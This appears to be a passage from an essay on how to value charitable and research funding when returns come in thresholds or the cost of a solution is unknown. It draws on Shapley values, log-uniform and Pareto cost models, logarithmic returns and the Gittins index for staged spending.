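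Suppose that in a village of 100 families the practice does 4 points of harm to each family that follows it. A family that refuses suffers a penalty of 10 points if all the others conform, 5 points if half do, and so on in proportion. A campaign persuades families to refuse, one at a time. After it has persuaded 59, the total harm is about 408 points, slightly more than the original 400, because the families that refuse still suffer a penalty. When the 60th family refuses, the penalty for refusing falls below 4 points for the other 40. They abandon the practice without further persuasion, and the harm falls to zero.

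An evaluator who measured the campaign after 59 families would find that it had done slight harm despite all the money spent. Someone who used that result to predict the value of persuading one more family would miss a gain of about 400 points. Côté and Steuwer compare this to using a measuring instrument that is accurate for one kind of programme but almost certain to miss the effects of another. A low reading for the second kind reflects the instrument's limits, so it is not evidence that the first kind is better.

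They accept that their example of a water treatment plant causes little trouble, because engineers can estimate the fixed cost in advance and returns are steady once the plant opens. But changes in social norms, they write, are "lumpy all the way down", because spending never reaches a level where returns become steady.

This contrast combines a difference in the shape of the curve with a difference in whether anyone knows where the threshold is. If persuading a family costs $1,000 and the tipping point is known to be 60 families, the campaign costs $60,000. A funder can then divide the benefit by the cost and compare the result with other projects, as with the bridge, which also yields nothing more once it is finished. The difficulty comes from not knowing the tipping point. The farmer in Côté and Steuwer's own example can solve her problem only because she knows that each rock needs two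 people.

### Shapley values

Côté and Steuwer say that contributions to a lumpy result can in principle be valued. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the result among the people who produced it. Each person's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join. Mnemosyne adds nothing if she joins first and one moved rock if she joins second, so her Shapley value is half a rock, and so is Scathach's.

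For contributor i in a group of n people, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining C, where v is the value a group can produce by itself.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends that donors maximise their Shapley values instead of their *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens with them and what would have happened without them. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. Neither could fund the joint project alone, so each would have a counterfactual impact of 15 from it, and the two figures would add up to twice the project's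 value. Each might therefore prefer the joint project, although the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley values would lead them to choose the separate projects.

Shapley values always add up to the total, and they give equal credit to people who play equal roles. Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the world would still have had it if either had been absent. Each therefore had a counterfactual impact of zero, but a Shapley value of half the total.

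These are good properties in a method of sharing credit, but a donor has to decide what to do. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and can't take it back. If Alice joins him, the world gains 15 units. If she funds her own project, it gains 10, because Bob's money achieves nothing. She should join him, even though her Shapley value is 7.5 if she does and 10 if she doesn't. Sempere's argument that maximising Shapley values produces the best total assumes that everyone maximises them, but Bob has already made his decision.

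The value also depends on how we count the contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations, which the government provides. The charity's cost per vaccination credited to it is $0.40 if the government counts as one contributor, but $2.20 if it counts as ten agencies that are all essential. The reminders have the same effect in both cases, so the way the government is counted should not determine whether a donor funds them.

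Exact Shapley values are also slow to compute, because the number of possible groups doubles with each additional contributor. Sempere suggests approximating them for large groups. Côté and Steuwer make the more basic objection that the inputs are missing. The formula requires the value that every possible group would produce, including groups that never formed. For a social norm, we would need to know how many families must refuse before the others do too, and often we know only that the number is between one and all of them.

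They conclude that we can't reliably work out the value of such programmes because we would need a Shapley value that we can't compute. But a funder can decide whether to make a grant by comparing the total good done with and without it, and doesn't need to divide the credit among everyone who contributed. If $6 million has already gone into the bridge, the last $2 million produces 40 units, even if we would credit the people who gave it with only 10. An unknown threshold makes this comparison uncertain too, but the funder has to estimate only one number rather than a value for every possible group of contributors.

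### Preferring known odds

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer malaria nets, because we know much more about what they achieve. This preference is a form of *ambiguity aversion*. In a standard example, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, although they have no reason to think that the second is less likely to pay out. GiveWell has similarly said that it prefers strong evidence that a donation does a lot of good to weak evidence that it does far more.

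Côté and Steuwer think ambiguity aversion is a legitimate reason to choose direct aid, but not one that everybody must accept. To show that a donor is wrong to support a campaign against child marriage, an effective altruist would have to argue that rationality requires ambiguity aversion. That would be awkward, because the movement's utilitarian founders and their successors have mostly rejected it. A utilitarian who preferred less ambiguous prospects for each individual would sometimes have to choose between what looks best for every person and what produces the most total well-being.

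The urns also differ from charities because both urns pay in money, while nets provide health and a campaign against child marriage provides freedom from domination. If every donor plays it safe with every donation, the second kind of good will always lose out. But direct aid can do harm, by weakening a government's incentive to provide services itself or by supporting an oppressive regime that controls access to those in need. A donor who plays it safe by trying above all to avoid doing harm might therefore prefer the campaign.

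From this, Côté and Steuwer conclude that donors may permissibly support either kind of charity. They still think effective altruists are right to criticise gifts to wealthy universities, which have neither advantage. When choosing among organisations with lumpy benefits, they suggest looking for qualities such as clear goals, transparency and a plausible route to success. Laboratory work suggests that campaigns against social norms may benefit from publishing opinion polls that show how many people want change, or from rewarding the first people who refuse to conform.

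The argument about neglected goods is persuasive for donors who value freedom separately from health, but it would apply even if the returns to freedom campaigns rose smoothly with funding. Donors who already include freedom in their measure of good should not count it again just because gains come in large steps.

### Extrapolating returns or estimating probabilities

Côté and Steuwer's objection is decisive against an evaluator who simply extrapolates past returns. It is much weaker against one who estimates the probability of success, as many funders of research and policy work do. Such an evaluator estimates how much a grant would raise the chance of crossing the threshold and multiplies that increase by the benefit. Suppose that ending a harmful practice in a region is worth as much as saving 2,000 lives, and a $1 million campaign would raise the chance of ending it by one percentage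 point. The expected value is 20 lives per million dollars. Past campaigns affect this estimate only as evidence about the chance of success, so a series of campaigns with no visible benefit doesn't automatically make the expected value zero.

Another grant to the campaign can be worth nothing even if a victory would do a great deal of good. If the campaign already has all the money it can use, or is certain to fail, the grant won't change its probability of winning.

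Côté and Steuwer anticipate this response and argue that such estimates are unlikely to be reliable or cheap to produce. Footbinding was confined to China, so campaigners there had no earlier victory over the same practice to learn from. Even when there are precedents, people can disagree about whether a case from one country applies to another. But this objection concerns the quality of the evidence, and would apply equally to an unstudied programme with smooth returns. Côté and Steuwer also acknowledge that unreliable estimates may still reliably favour some programmes over others.

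A funder can often decide without a precise probability. If the alternative saves 5 lives per million dollars, the campaign needs to raise the chance of success by only 0.25 percentage points to match it. An evaluator who is confident that the increase is between 0.5 and 4 points can choose the campaign without narrowing the range further. If the plausible range is 0.01 to 2 points, the choice depends on whether the evaluator is willing to average over it. Averaging gives a ranking, though it may be rough. An evaluator who thinks the evidence is too weak to support any particular average may have to accept that neither option is better.

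An evaluator who does average should probably start with a low probability. Côté and Steuwer themselves cite research suggesting that up to 75% of tested social programmes had no measurable benefit. Those tests may have missed some lumpy benefits, but campaigners have an interest in believing that they missed most of them. If the benefit is worth 2,000 lives, overestimating the increase in the chance of success by one percentage point adds 20 lives per million dollars to the estimate, four times what the alternative saves.

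## When nobody knows what the fix will cost

Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives, and the cost of developing it is equally likely to be any multiple of $10 million up to $100 million. Whatever the true cost, there is a threshold, because spending less than that saves nobody. But for a funder who doesn't know the cost, each additional $10 million adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth 100 lives on average. The uncertainty turns one large step into ten small ones. If the cost were equally likely to be any amount up to $100 million, the expected number of lives saved would rise steadily with each dollar spent.

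To write this generally, let V now stand for the value of a complete solution and x for total spending on the problem. D is still the problem's difficulty, the total spending that solves it. F(x) is the probability that D is x or less, and f(x) is the slope of F, which gives the probability per dollar that the threshold lies right at x. Then

expected total value = V·F(x)

expected marginal value = V·f(x)

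The second line follows from the first because the marginal value is the slope of the returns function. Both apply before anyone has started work. A funder who has already spent x, and would have noticed a solution, can rule out every value of D up to x. The remaining probability is 1 − F(x), and dividing by it makes the surviving possibilities add up to 1 again:

expected marginal value, given no solution so far = V·f(x) / (1 − F(x))

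The fraction f(x)/(1 − F(x)) is the *hazard rate*, the chance per further dollar of solving the problem now if nobody has yet. After $50 million without a drug, five possible amounts remain, so the next $10 million has a one-in-five chance of success and is worth 200 lives instead of 100.

A project can have a high overall chance of success even when the next dollar spent on it is worth nothing. Suppose a seawall and a cancer vaccine would each be worth $100 billion. The seawall will cost between $10 billion and $20 billion, with every amount in that range equally likely, and has received $2 billion. The vaccine has a 90% chance of being unachievable at any budget and a 10% chance of needing at most another $1 billion, with every amount up to that limit equally likely. Although the vaccine will probably fail, the next dollar spent on it is worth $10 in expectation, while the next dollar for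 the seawall is worth nothing by itself because it can't bring the total to $10 billion.

The words "by itself" matter because other funders may also contribute. If they will bring the seawall's total to $15 billion by some deadline regardless, an extra dollar now raises the final total by a dollar, so it is worth $10 there too. The relevant probability is the one near the problem's final total.

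### Cotton-Barratt's model

These formulas need a distribution for D, which is hard to supply where it is most needed. Cotton-Barratt proposes a simple one for problems whose difficulty we don't know even to within a factor of ten. The examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, a question about prime numbers.

The model assumes that a problem is completely unsolved until spending reaches D and completely solved from then on. It is meant for one-off problems, mainly in research but also in politics, where past work gives little guide to the cost. Giving every child a laptop is different, because it repeats a familiar task whose cost we could estimate fairly well. Dividing a research problem into parts doesn't necessarily help, since one part may contain nearly all the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a fixed D is a simplification, because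 success also depends on how well the money is spent and on luck.

As a rough test of ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of costs should hold more than 30% of the probability. Someone that uncertain will usually have a smooth distribution with a single broad peak when costs are on a logarithmic scale. A flat box is a crude but usable approximation to such a peak. This is the *log-uniform* distribution, in which every doubling of cost within the range has the same chance of containing the answer. If the range runs from a to b, then

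F(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

f(x) = 1 / (x·ln(b/a))

hazard rate = 1 / (x·ln(b/x))

The first formula gives logarithmic returns. Going from $2 billion to $4 billion adds as much to the chance of success as going from $200 billion to $400 billion, so an extra dollar adds a hundred times as much at $2 billion as at $200 billion.

Suppose solving a problem is worth $1 trillion, and the cost of solving it is log-uniform between $1 billion and $1 trillion. The cost then has a one-third chance of falling in each tenfold step of that range, which is slightly above the 30% test's limit.

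| Total spent | Chance of a solution by then | Next dollar, judged at the outset | Next dollar, given no solution yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 0% | $145 | $145 |
| $10bn | 33% | $14 | $22 |
| $100bn | 67% | $1.40 | $4.30 |
| $368bn | 86% | $0.39 | $2.70 |
| $900bn | 98% | $0.16 | $10.50 |

After $10 billion has been spent without a solution, the next dollar is worth about $22. After $100 billion, it is worth about $4. Its value falls only about fivefold while spending rises tenfold, because the failures rule out the lower possible costs of a solution and leave a narrower range.

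The last two rows show a flaw in the model. The value of the next dollar falls until spending reaches about $368 billion, then rises, because the model assumes that $1 trillion will certainly be enough and success must therefore be close as spending approaches that limit. Few funders would believe this about a real problem, so the box is unreliable near its upper end.

The *Pareto distribution* has no upper limit. Cotton-Barratt describes it as the natural choice for someone with no information about the scale of a problem, since it has the same shape at every scale. Its hazard rate after x dollars is α/x, where a larger α means the solution is more likely to be close. If we choose α so that the next dollar is worth $22 at $10 billion, it is worth $2 at $100 billion, compared with $4 in the box model. Both versions divide by x, so in both a dollar is worth more on a problem that has received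 less money. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find it easier to estimate a range of costs than a value for α.

When α is above 1, the Pareto model implies that the expected remaining cost is proportional to what people have already spent. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the converse for the lifetimes of technologies: if expected remaining life is proportional to present age, lifetimes follow a power law, which is the Pareto shape. *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an early use of the Pareto distribution by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen. They used it to model the time until researchers can see how much work remains on artificial general intelligence (AGI). They concluded that the Pareto distribution gives more weight to short-term strategies than a normal distribution with the same median.

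A funder may also know that success is not imminent. In Cotton-Barratt's example, another $100 today will not produce fusion today. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* extends its basic model to handle this case. The basic model starts from the time, researchers and computing power that have gone into AGI and from the failure to build it by the end of 2020. The extension lets an analyst rule out the next few years and keep the rest of the distribution.

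### Known and unknown minimum budgets

Now suppose that everyone knows the solution, worth $1 trillion, will cost exactly $50 billion, and that funders have already spent $10 billion. A gift of $1 million achieves nothing if no more money follows. But the remaining $40 billion would deliver the whole $1 trillion, or $25 of value per dollar.

With the log-uniform range, the same $1 million has an expected value of about $22 million. A commitment of $40 billion would take total spending from $10 billion to $50 billion and have a 35% chance of success, for an average expected value of about $8.70 per dollar. The small donor does better when the cost is unknown, while the large funder does better when it is known. This is partly because the unknown problem is likely to be more expensive, since after $10 billion without success it is as likely as not to need more than $100 billion. A large funder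 could also stop as soon as the solution appeared, so its expected spending would be less than the full $40 billion.

Confusing the two cases can lead to large errors. An EA Forum post, *beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, warns against treating a best guess of D as though it were the known cost. Suppose the best guess is $100 billion, the rest of the world will spend $80 billion, and a coalition of donors could add $40 billion. On the best guess, the coalition is certain to make the difference. If D is instead log-uniform between $10 billion and $1 trillion, the extra money raises the chance of success by

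ln(120/80) / ln(1,000/10) = 8.8 percentage points

Widening the range to between $1 billion and $10 trillion halves the figure to 4.4, even though the best guess hasn't changed, because the same money covers a smaller share of the range.

A best guess can also make extra money look worse than it is. If the rest of the world will spend only $20 billion, the coalition's $40 billion would add 24 percentage points to the chance of success on the narrower of the two ranges. But it seems useless under the best guess, because the total would fall well short of $100 billion.

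The post suggests moderate fatalism. Donors should expect that they probably won't make the difference, but recognise that a small increase in the chance of success may be worth the cost.

It also gives a reason not to average importance and tractability separately. Imagine that a coin toss decides which of two puzzles is in a box. One pays $1,000 but has only a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about 50%, so multiplying them values an hour's work at about $250. The hour is worth only about $1, because the large prize and the high chance of success never occur together. Someone who is unsure whether a problem is huge and hopeless or minor and easy can make the same mistake.

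### Christiano's case for local linearity

In the log-uniform example, when spending stands at $10 billion, adding $1 million produces about $22 of value per dollar. Adding $1 billion instead produces an average of $20.70 per dollar, and adding $10 billion produces an average of $15. A donor adding 10% to the total can therefore assume that every dollar is worth as much as the first and overestimate the value by only about 5%.

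In *Linearity*, an essay for 80,000 Hours, Christiano argues for a general working assumption that the value of a resource is very likely to be linear for changes small compared with the existing supply, and diminishing over most of the range. Returns are likely to increase only for someone who comes to control most of the supply, and even then only sometimes. So $2 million should do about twice as much good as $1 million, and persuading two senators should do about twice as much good as persuading one.

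One objection is that a bill needs a majority. Christiano replies that we rarely know how much support already exists or exactly how much will be needed. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes and its existing support is equally likely to be any number from 40 to 59. One more senator is decisive only if the bill has exactly 50 votes, a chance of 1 in 20. Two more are decisive if it has 49 or 50, a chance of 2 in 20. Each extra senator adds the same 1 in 20 chance, so their value is linear even though the vote has a sharp threshold.

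Christiano also argues that returns cannot change very quickly without a specific threshold to explain it. If a project has $10 million, and a second extra million would do half as much good as the first, then on the same trend the tenth would do about a five-hundredth as much good as the first, which is rarely plausible. Detailed stories about thresholds are also suspect, because they often leave out indirect effects, such as money that a donation frees for other projects. The bill or funding gap that looks decisive today may not be the one that matters in five years.

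Finally, people can sometimes exchange a small amount of influence for a chance at a large amount, as in a donor lottery. In the known $50 billion case, staking $400 million on a fair 1-in-100 chance of winning the missing $40 billion would have an expected value of $25 per dollar, the same as a funder with the full sum would get. Nobody offers a bet of that size, but the argument works better for smaller thresholds, and politicians do something similar when they trade votes.

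The arguments from uncertainty are convincing when the range of possible thresholds is much larger than the gift. They don't apply to a donor who knows the threshold. Christiano also defines the existing supply broadly, as all the resources people devote to similar goals, and would count a very narrow cause as part of a larger one. Almost any gift is small by that definition, but a donor choosing between two young fields may be considering a gift that would double the budget of either.

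Linearity also doesn't determine how steep the line is. Where f is zero, value is still linear in funding, but $1 million and $2 million are both worth nothing.

### When uncertainty doesn't help

Cotton-Barratt identifies one such case, a problem that combines an uncertain task with a predictable and repetitive one. Suppose the research behind a vaccine will cost between $100 million and $100 billion, with a log-uniform distribution, and making and distributing the vaccine will cost another $20 billion. The total cost is then at least $20.1 billion and has a 50% chance of being below $23.2 billion, so the returns look much more like a step than a logarithm.

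A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 EA Forum post, illustrates this with COVID-19 vaccines. When the virus appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have given an appreciable chance of solving the problem, because $2 million could not vaccinate billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could. The commenter describes logarithmic returns as a guess for people who know nothing about a problem's structure, which they should drop once they know something. Early spending can still be valuable if it attracts later money, but in this case the later money was obviously coming anyway.

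A known but slow method produces the opposite pattern. If patient, repetitive work is sure to solve a problem for $100 billion, and someone may find a quicker way, returns are roughly logarithmic at first, then jump at $100 billion because there is a large chance that nobody finds a quicker way before then.

The range of possible costs may also be too narrow for the uncertainty to make much difference. If engineers are confident that a bridge will cost between $9 billion and $11 billion, and only $5 billion has been raised, a donor is in almost the same position as one who knows the exact cost.

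Engineers are often overconfident about costs, though. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared actual with estimated costs for 4,677 information technology projects. The median project came in on budget, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their budgets. The worst overrun was on a small piece of software customisation, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. Above twice the budget, costs followed a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.3, so a project that has already cost twice its budget has about a 41% chance of reaching four times. The data leave out cancelled projects, which probably did worse. A funder who is told that a project needs exactly $50 billion should therefore put a fair amount of probability on higher figures. But this uncertainty doesn't make a small gift worth much when the project has only $5 billion.

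Uncertainty about the cost doesn't help if even the lowest estimate is more than the world will ever spend. If a problem will cost between $1 trillion and $100 trillion to solve, and the world will never spend more than $10 billion on it, the world has no chance of solving it.

Some problems may also be impossible. The formulas so far assume that enough money will eventually work. In a discussion of the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the value of the work by p, the probability that a solution exists. The value of p should itself fall as failures accumulate, since failure is what we would expect if the problem were impossible. If p was the probability at the outset, the expected marginal value after x dollars without success is

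V·p·f(x) / (1 − p·F(x))

Suppose the $1 trillion problem had a 50% chance of being solvable. After $10 billion is spent without success, that chance falls to 40%, and the next dollar is worth $8.70 instead of $22. After $100 billion, the chance is 25%, and the next dollar is worth about $1.10 instead of $4.30. The strange rise in the next dollar's value near $1 trillion also disappears, because continued failure now makes it more likely that the problem can't be solved.

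### When returns still increase

The expected marginal value at the outset is V·f(x), so returns increase wherever f rises. A log-uniform f falls throughout its range, so the box model rules out increasing returns by assumption, except at the lower edge of that range, where f jumps up from zero.

A simple way to check for increasing returns is to compare successive doublings of spending. Each doubling costs twice as much as the one before, so it must have twice the chance of success to keep the value per dollar constant. If going from $1 billion to $2 billion has a 2% chance of solving a problem, going from $2 billion to $4 billion must have more than a 4% chance for returns to increase. A 3% chance would be higher than the first doubling's but would still mean diminishing returns.

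How long this can continue depends on how uncertain we are. A *lognormal* distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, is a smoother alternative to the box. Suppose the median cost is $100 billion and there is about a two-thirds chance that the true cost is within a factor of ten of that. Then f rises only until spending reaches about $500 million, and returns diminish from there. If there is instead a two-thirds chance that the true cost is within a factor of two of the median, f rises until about $62 billion. A field that has received $10 billion would be well into diminishing returns in the first case but still far from them in the second.

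The hazard rate keeps rising a little longer, because each failure also rules out some cheaper possibilities. *Stochastic Processes with Modified Lognormal Distribution Featuring Flexible Upper Tail* (2025) describes how the hazard rate of a lognormal distribution starts at zero, rises to a maximum and then slowly falls back towards zero. So someone who claims that a problem has increasing returns at the present level of spending needs a reason to think that the early money was very unlikely to succeed, and that most of the likely costs are above what has already been spent and within a fairly narrow range.

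### Fields with many problems

A single problem of unknown difficulty has logarithmic returns only in expectation, because the money either solves it or doesn't. Cotton-Barratt argues that a field with many different problems should show roughly logarithmic returns in its actual results as well.

Imagine a branch of medicine with fifteen unsolved problems, where solving any one would save 100 lives. Five would cost $1 million each to solve, five $10 million and five $100 million. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first $5 million saves 500 lives, the next $50 million saves another 500 and the next $500 million saves 500 more.

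The argument works only if the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, difficulty has little correlation with benefit, and no single problem is worth far more than the others. If one discovery accounts for most of a field's value, the field has a threshold, and the single-problem model describes it better.

Returns can be roughly logarithmic even if researchers don't know which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt compares perfect knowledge, in which researchers take problems in order of benefit per dollar, with complete ignorance, in which they work on all of them at once. One spreadsheet example has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. With logarithmic returns, the marginal value at 1,000 units of spending would be a fifth of what it was at 200. When researchers work on all the problems at once, it is about a quarter.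 Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it falls by a factor of only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems, which cover a much wider range of difficulty, it falls by a factor of 1.9. Marginal value falls more slowly than logarithmically near the end because fewer problems remain to share the money. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens often, since work on a field usually raises new questions.

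Cotton-Barratt calls the result the *law of logarithmic returns*, though it is a law only in the loose sense that Moore's law is. Under this law, exponential growth in spending produces linear progress over time. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached a similar conclusion in 1978 by working backwards from the observation that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown roughly linearly while investment has risen exponentially, though there are other possible explanations.

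The law makes rough estimates easy. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. Each 3% increase in total resources then adds about 0.6 months. The estimate depends on the assumption that research produced the whole gain.

Later evidence of the same kind is less conclusive than it looks. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) analysed 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents. They found that the number of publications grew exponentially while their measure of knowledge grew almost linearly, both in science as a whole and in individual disciplines. The measure is the difference between two kinds of entropy in the citation network. Such entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of papers, which grows linearly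 when the number of papers grows exponentially. The measure could therefore hardly have grown faster than linearly for long, whatever scientists were discovering. Kang and colleagues also found points, often around a breakthrough, where the growth rate of a field's knowledge changed without any noticeable change in the number of publications. A smooth logarithmic curve would miss these changes.

Mathematical conjectures may offer a test of returns to effort that doesn't depend on citations. The post on the 100-fold range infers logarithmic returns from two trends: mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) examines 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been settled. A constant 1% chance of proof per year fitted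 the data reasonably well, but so did several other patterns, and Hisano and Sornette warned that the data were too sparse and incomplete for a firm conclusion. They also found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. If the number of mathematicians grew at that rate too, the effort available for each conjecture stayed about the same, and a constant rate of proof would not show what extra effort achieves.

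Like the earlier figures on computer chips, all these studies compare different years. Experiments with AI systems avoid that weakness because researchers can vary the budget and keep the problems fixed. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested language models on open conjectures about integer sequences. The share solved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, which is the logarithmic pattern. With up to $200 for each of 100 conjectures, the models solved between 29% and 44%. The models knew their budgets, which may have affected how they worked.

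*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) used harder problems: 68 open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. It reported a 3% success rate at $300 per attempt, or about $10,000 per solution. Further attempts solved more, but there were too few to show the shape of the curve. *DecompRL* (2026) starts from a pattern that earlier studies often found in AI models' success rates over repeated attempts. If the pattern holds, the distribution of attempts needed across problems has a single peak on a logarithmic scale, much as Cotton-Barratt assumed for costs.

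The OEIS result is the best direct evidence here for the law, but it comes from small mathematical problems on which one kind of worker can spend any amount of money. We can infer little from it about campaigns or vaccine programmes, which may have fixed costs that ingenuity cannot remove.

### How much tractability can vary

The post on the 100-fold range uses logarithmic returns to limit how much tractability can differ between problems. In its example, someone accepts that problem A is 300 times as large as problem B but suggests that A might be 100 times less tractable. The post argues that the tractability claim is much stronger than it sounds.

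The post's baseline is a problem that doubling the resources has a 10% chance of solving. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable, but opportunities that good are rare. If a problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would have a 1% chance of solving it, so reaching roughly 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present resources. The post argues that most solvable problems are easier than this. Most problems worth considering should therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling, a 100-fold range. The scale 80,000 Hours uses for this factor covers a 10,000-fold range.

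The log-uniform model gives a similar answer. If solving a problem is certain to take between one and 1,000 times its present spending, that range contains ten doublings. Each is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem, so the next doubling has a 10% chance. For that chance to be only 1%, the range would have to contain 100 doublings, and its upper end would be about 10³⁰ times present spending, far beyond any real budget.

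But the calculation assumes that a solution exists and that the range begins at the present level of spending. If there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that a problem is solvable, a doubling that would otherwise have a 10% chance of success has a 0.01% chance. The post excludes problems that may be impossible and those, such as teleportation, that nobody knows how to attack. It also excludes problems whose returns are far from logarithmic, such as the aqueduct and the bridge, which have known thresholds.

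One of the post's examples of a very hard problem is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The post's 2022 guess was that 1,000 times the resources would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of proving it. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with the AI model Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. This doesn't test the estimate, because the proof came from a new tool and not from 1,000 times as many mathematicians. But it shows that better technology can sharply reduce a problem's difficulty. A model with a fixed D leaves out this possibility, which may be a reason to wait.

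Commenters on the post raised another difficulty. Suppose two problems are equally important and equally cost-effective at the margin, but one has received 1,000 times less money. The product of the three factors must be the same for both, so the less-funded problem must be 1,000 times less tractable. The 100-fold limit therefore implies that such pairs hardly ever occur, which is an empirical claim about how the world has spent its money.

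It is most likely to fail for very neglected problems. One commenter studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible area for donations but rejected it after finding no organisations working on it. Doubling the tiny existing budget would have achieved almost nothing, because a donor would first have had to pay for people and institutions able to use the money. In such a field, low existing spending raises the neglectedness score but may also lower tractability, possibly by more than a factor of 100.

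## Spending in stages while the cost becomes clearer

A funder who doesn't know what a solution will cost rarely has to pay for it all in advance. They can spend some money, see whether it works, and then decide whether to continue. The option to stop can make a problem worth funding even when the expected cost of solving it looks too high.

Suppose a fix is worth 200 units of good and will cost either $10 million or $100 million, with equal probability. Money spent elsewhere yields 4 units per $1 million. The expected cost is $55 million, so a funder who commits to finishing gets 200/55, or about 3.6 units per million, which is less than the money would yield elsewhere. But a funder who spends only $10 million has a 50% chance of gaining 200 units, an average of 10 units per million. If the first $10 million doesn't produce the fix, the fix must cost $100 million. Spending the remaining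 $90 million would yield 200/90, or about 2.2 units per million, so the funder should stop and spend that money elsewhere.

With a budget of $100 million, the three plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Expected good from the fix | Expected good from the rest of the budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything elsewhere | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Commit to finishing the fix | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| Spend $10m on the fix, then stop | 100 | 360 | 460 |

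Dividing the benefit by the expected cost gives the wrong answer because the expected cost includes money the funder would never choose to spend. If the expensive version cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, the expected cost would rise to $505 million, but the first $10 million would still yield 10 units per million.

### The best stopping point

A funder who looks only at the first stage can also make the wrong choice. Suppose the fix has a 10% chance of costing $10 million and a 90% chance of costing $30 million. The first $10 million yields only 2 units per million, half as much as the alternative. But the expected cost of finishing is $28 million, which yields about 7.1 units per million, so the funder should start and keep going.

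The general rule is to consider every point at which the funder could stop. If they have already spent x without success and plan to continue until total spending reaches s, the return on that plan is

V · P(D ≤ s, given D > x) / E[min(D, s) − x, given D > x]

The numerator is the value of the solution times the chance of finding it before the money for this plan runs out. The denominator is the expected further spending, which is less than s − x if the solution could be found early. The funder calculates this ratio for every possible s and compares the highest value with the return elsewhere.

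This works because a plan's expected gain over spending the money elsewhere is its expected benefit minus r times its expected spending, where r is the return elsewhere. That gain is positive when the ratio of expected benefit to expected spending is above r, so some plan is worth starting exactly when the highest ratio is above r. The funder repeats the calculation after each failure. In the first example, if money elsewhere yielded 2 units per million instead of 4, the funder should continue after the first $10 million failed, because the ratio at that point, 2.2, is above 2.

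Two rules from earlier sections are special cases. If D is known, stopping before D achieves nothing, and the plan to finish has a ratio of V/(D − x), the benefit of completion divided by the remaining cost. If D is uncertain and the hazard rate falls as spending rises, the best plan is to take the smallest possible step, because the ratio for any longer plan is V times a weighted average of the hazard rates along the way, and lower rates later on reduce that average. The highest ratio is then V times the present hazard rate, which is the expected marginal value. If the hazard rate instead rises all the way, the best plan is to finish, and the ratio is V divided by the expected remaining cost.

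In the log-uniform example of a $1 trillion problem that has already received $10 billion, the next dollar is worth about $22, but committing to finish would return about $4.90 per dollar. A funder who could get $10 per dollar elsewhere should continue, but stop if total spending reaches about $28 billion without a solution.

This ratio is a form of the *Gittins index*, which the mathematician John Gittins used to solve the "multi-armed bandit" problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. *Properties of the Gittins Index with Application to Optimal Scheduling* (Aalto, Ayesta and Righter, 2010) covers the version for jobs of unknown length that share one computer. A job's index is its chance of finishing within some further stretch of work, divided by the expected amount of work used. The stretch is chosen to make this ratio as high as possible. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and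 Terenin, 2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. In the first example, the index is 10 units per million because a funder who could get a certain return of 10 units per million elsewhere would be indifferent between taking it and starting on the fix.

A funder can also use the index to decide whether to spread money across problems or concentrate it. Aalto and colleagues study how to minimize the total waiting time for a set of jobs that look identical at the start. If the hazard rate falls as work proceeds, the best policy is to work on all the jobs evenly, because a job that remains unfinished after some work is less promising than one that has received less. If the expected remaining work never rises above its starting level, it is best to finish one job before beginning the next. A funder facing ten equally valuable diseases, each with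 its own uncertain cost, could use the same test. But these results assume that work on one problem reveals nothing about the others and that there is enough money to finish them all eventually.

### Paying to learn the cost

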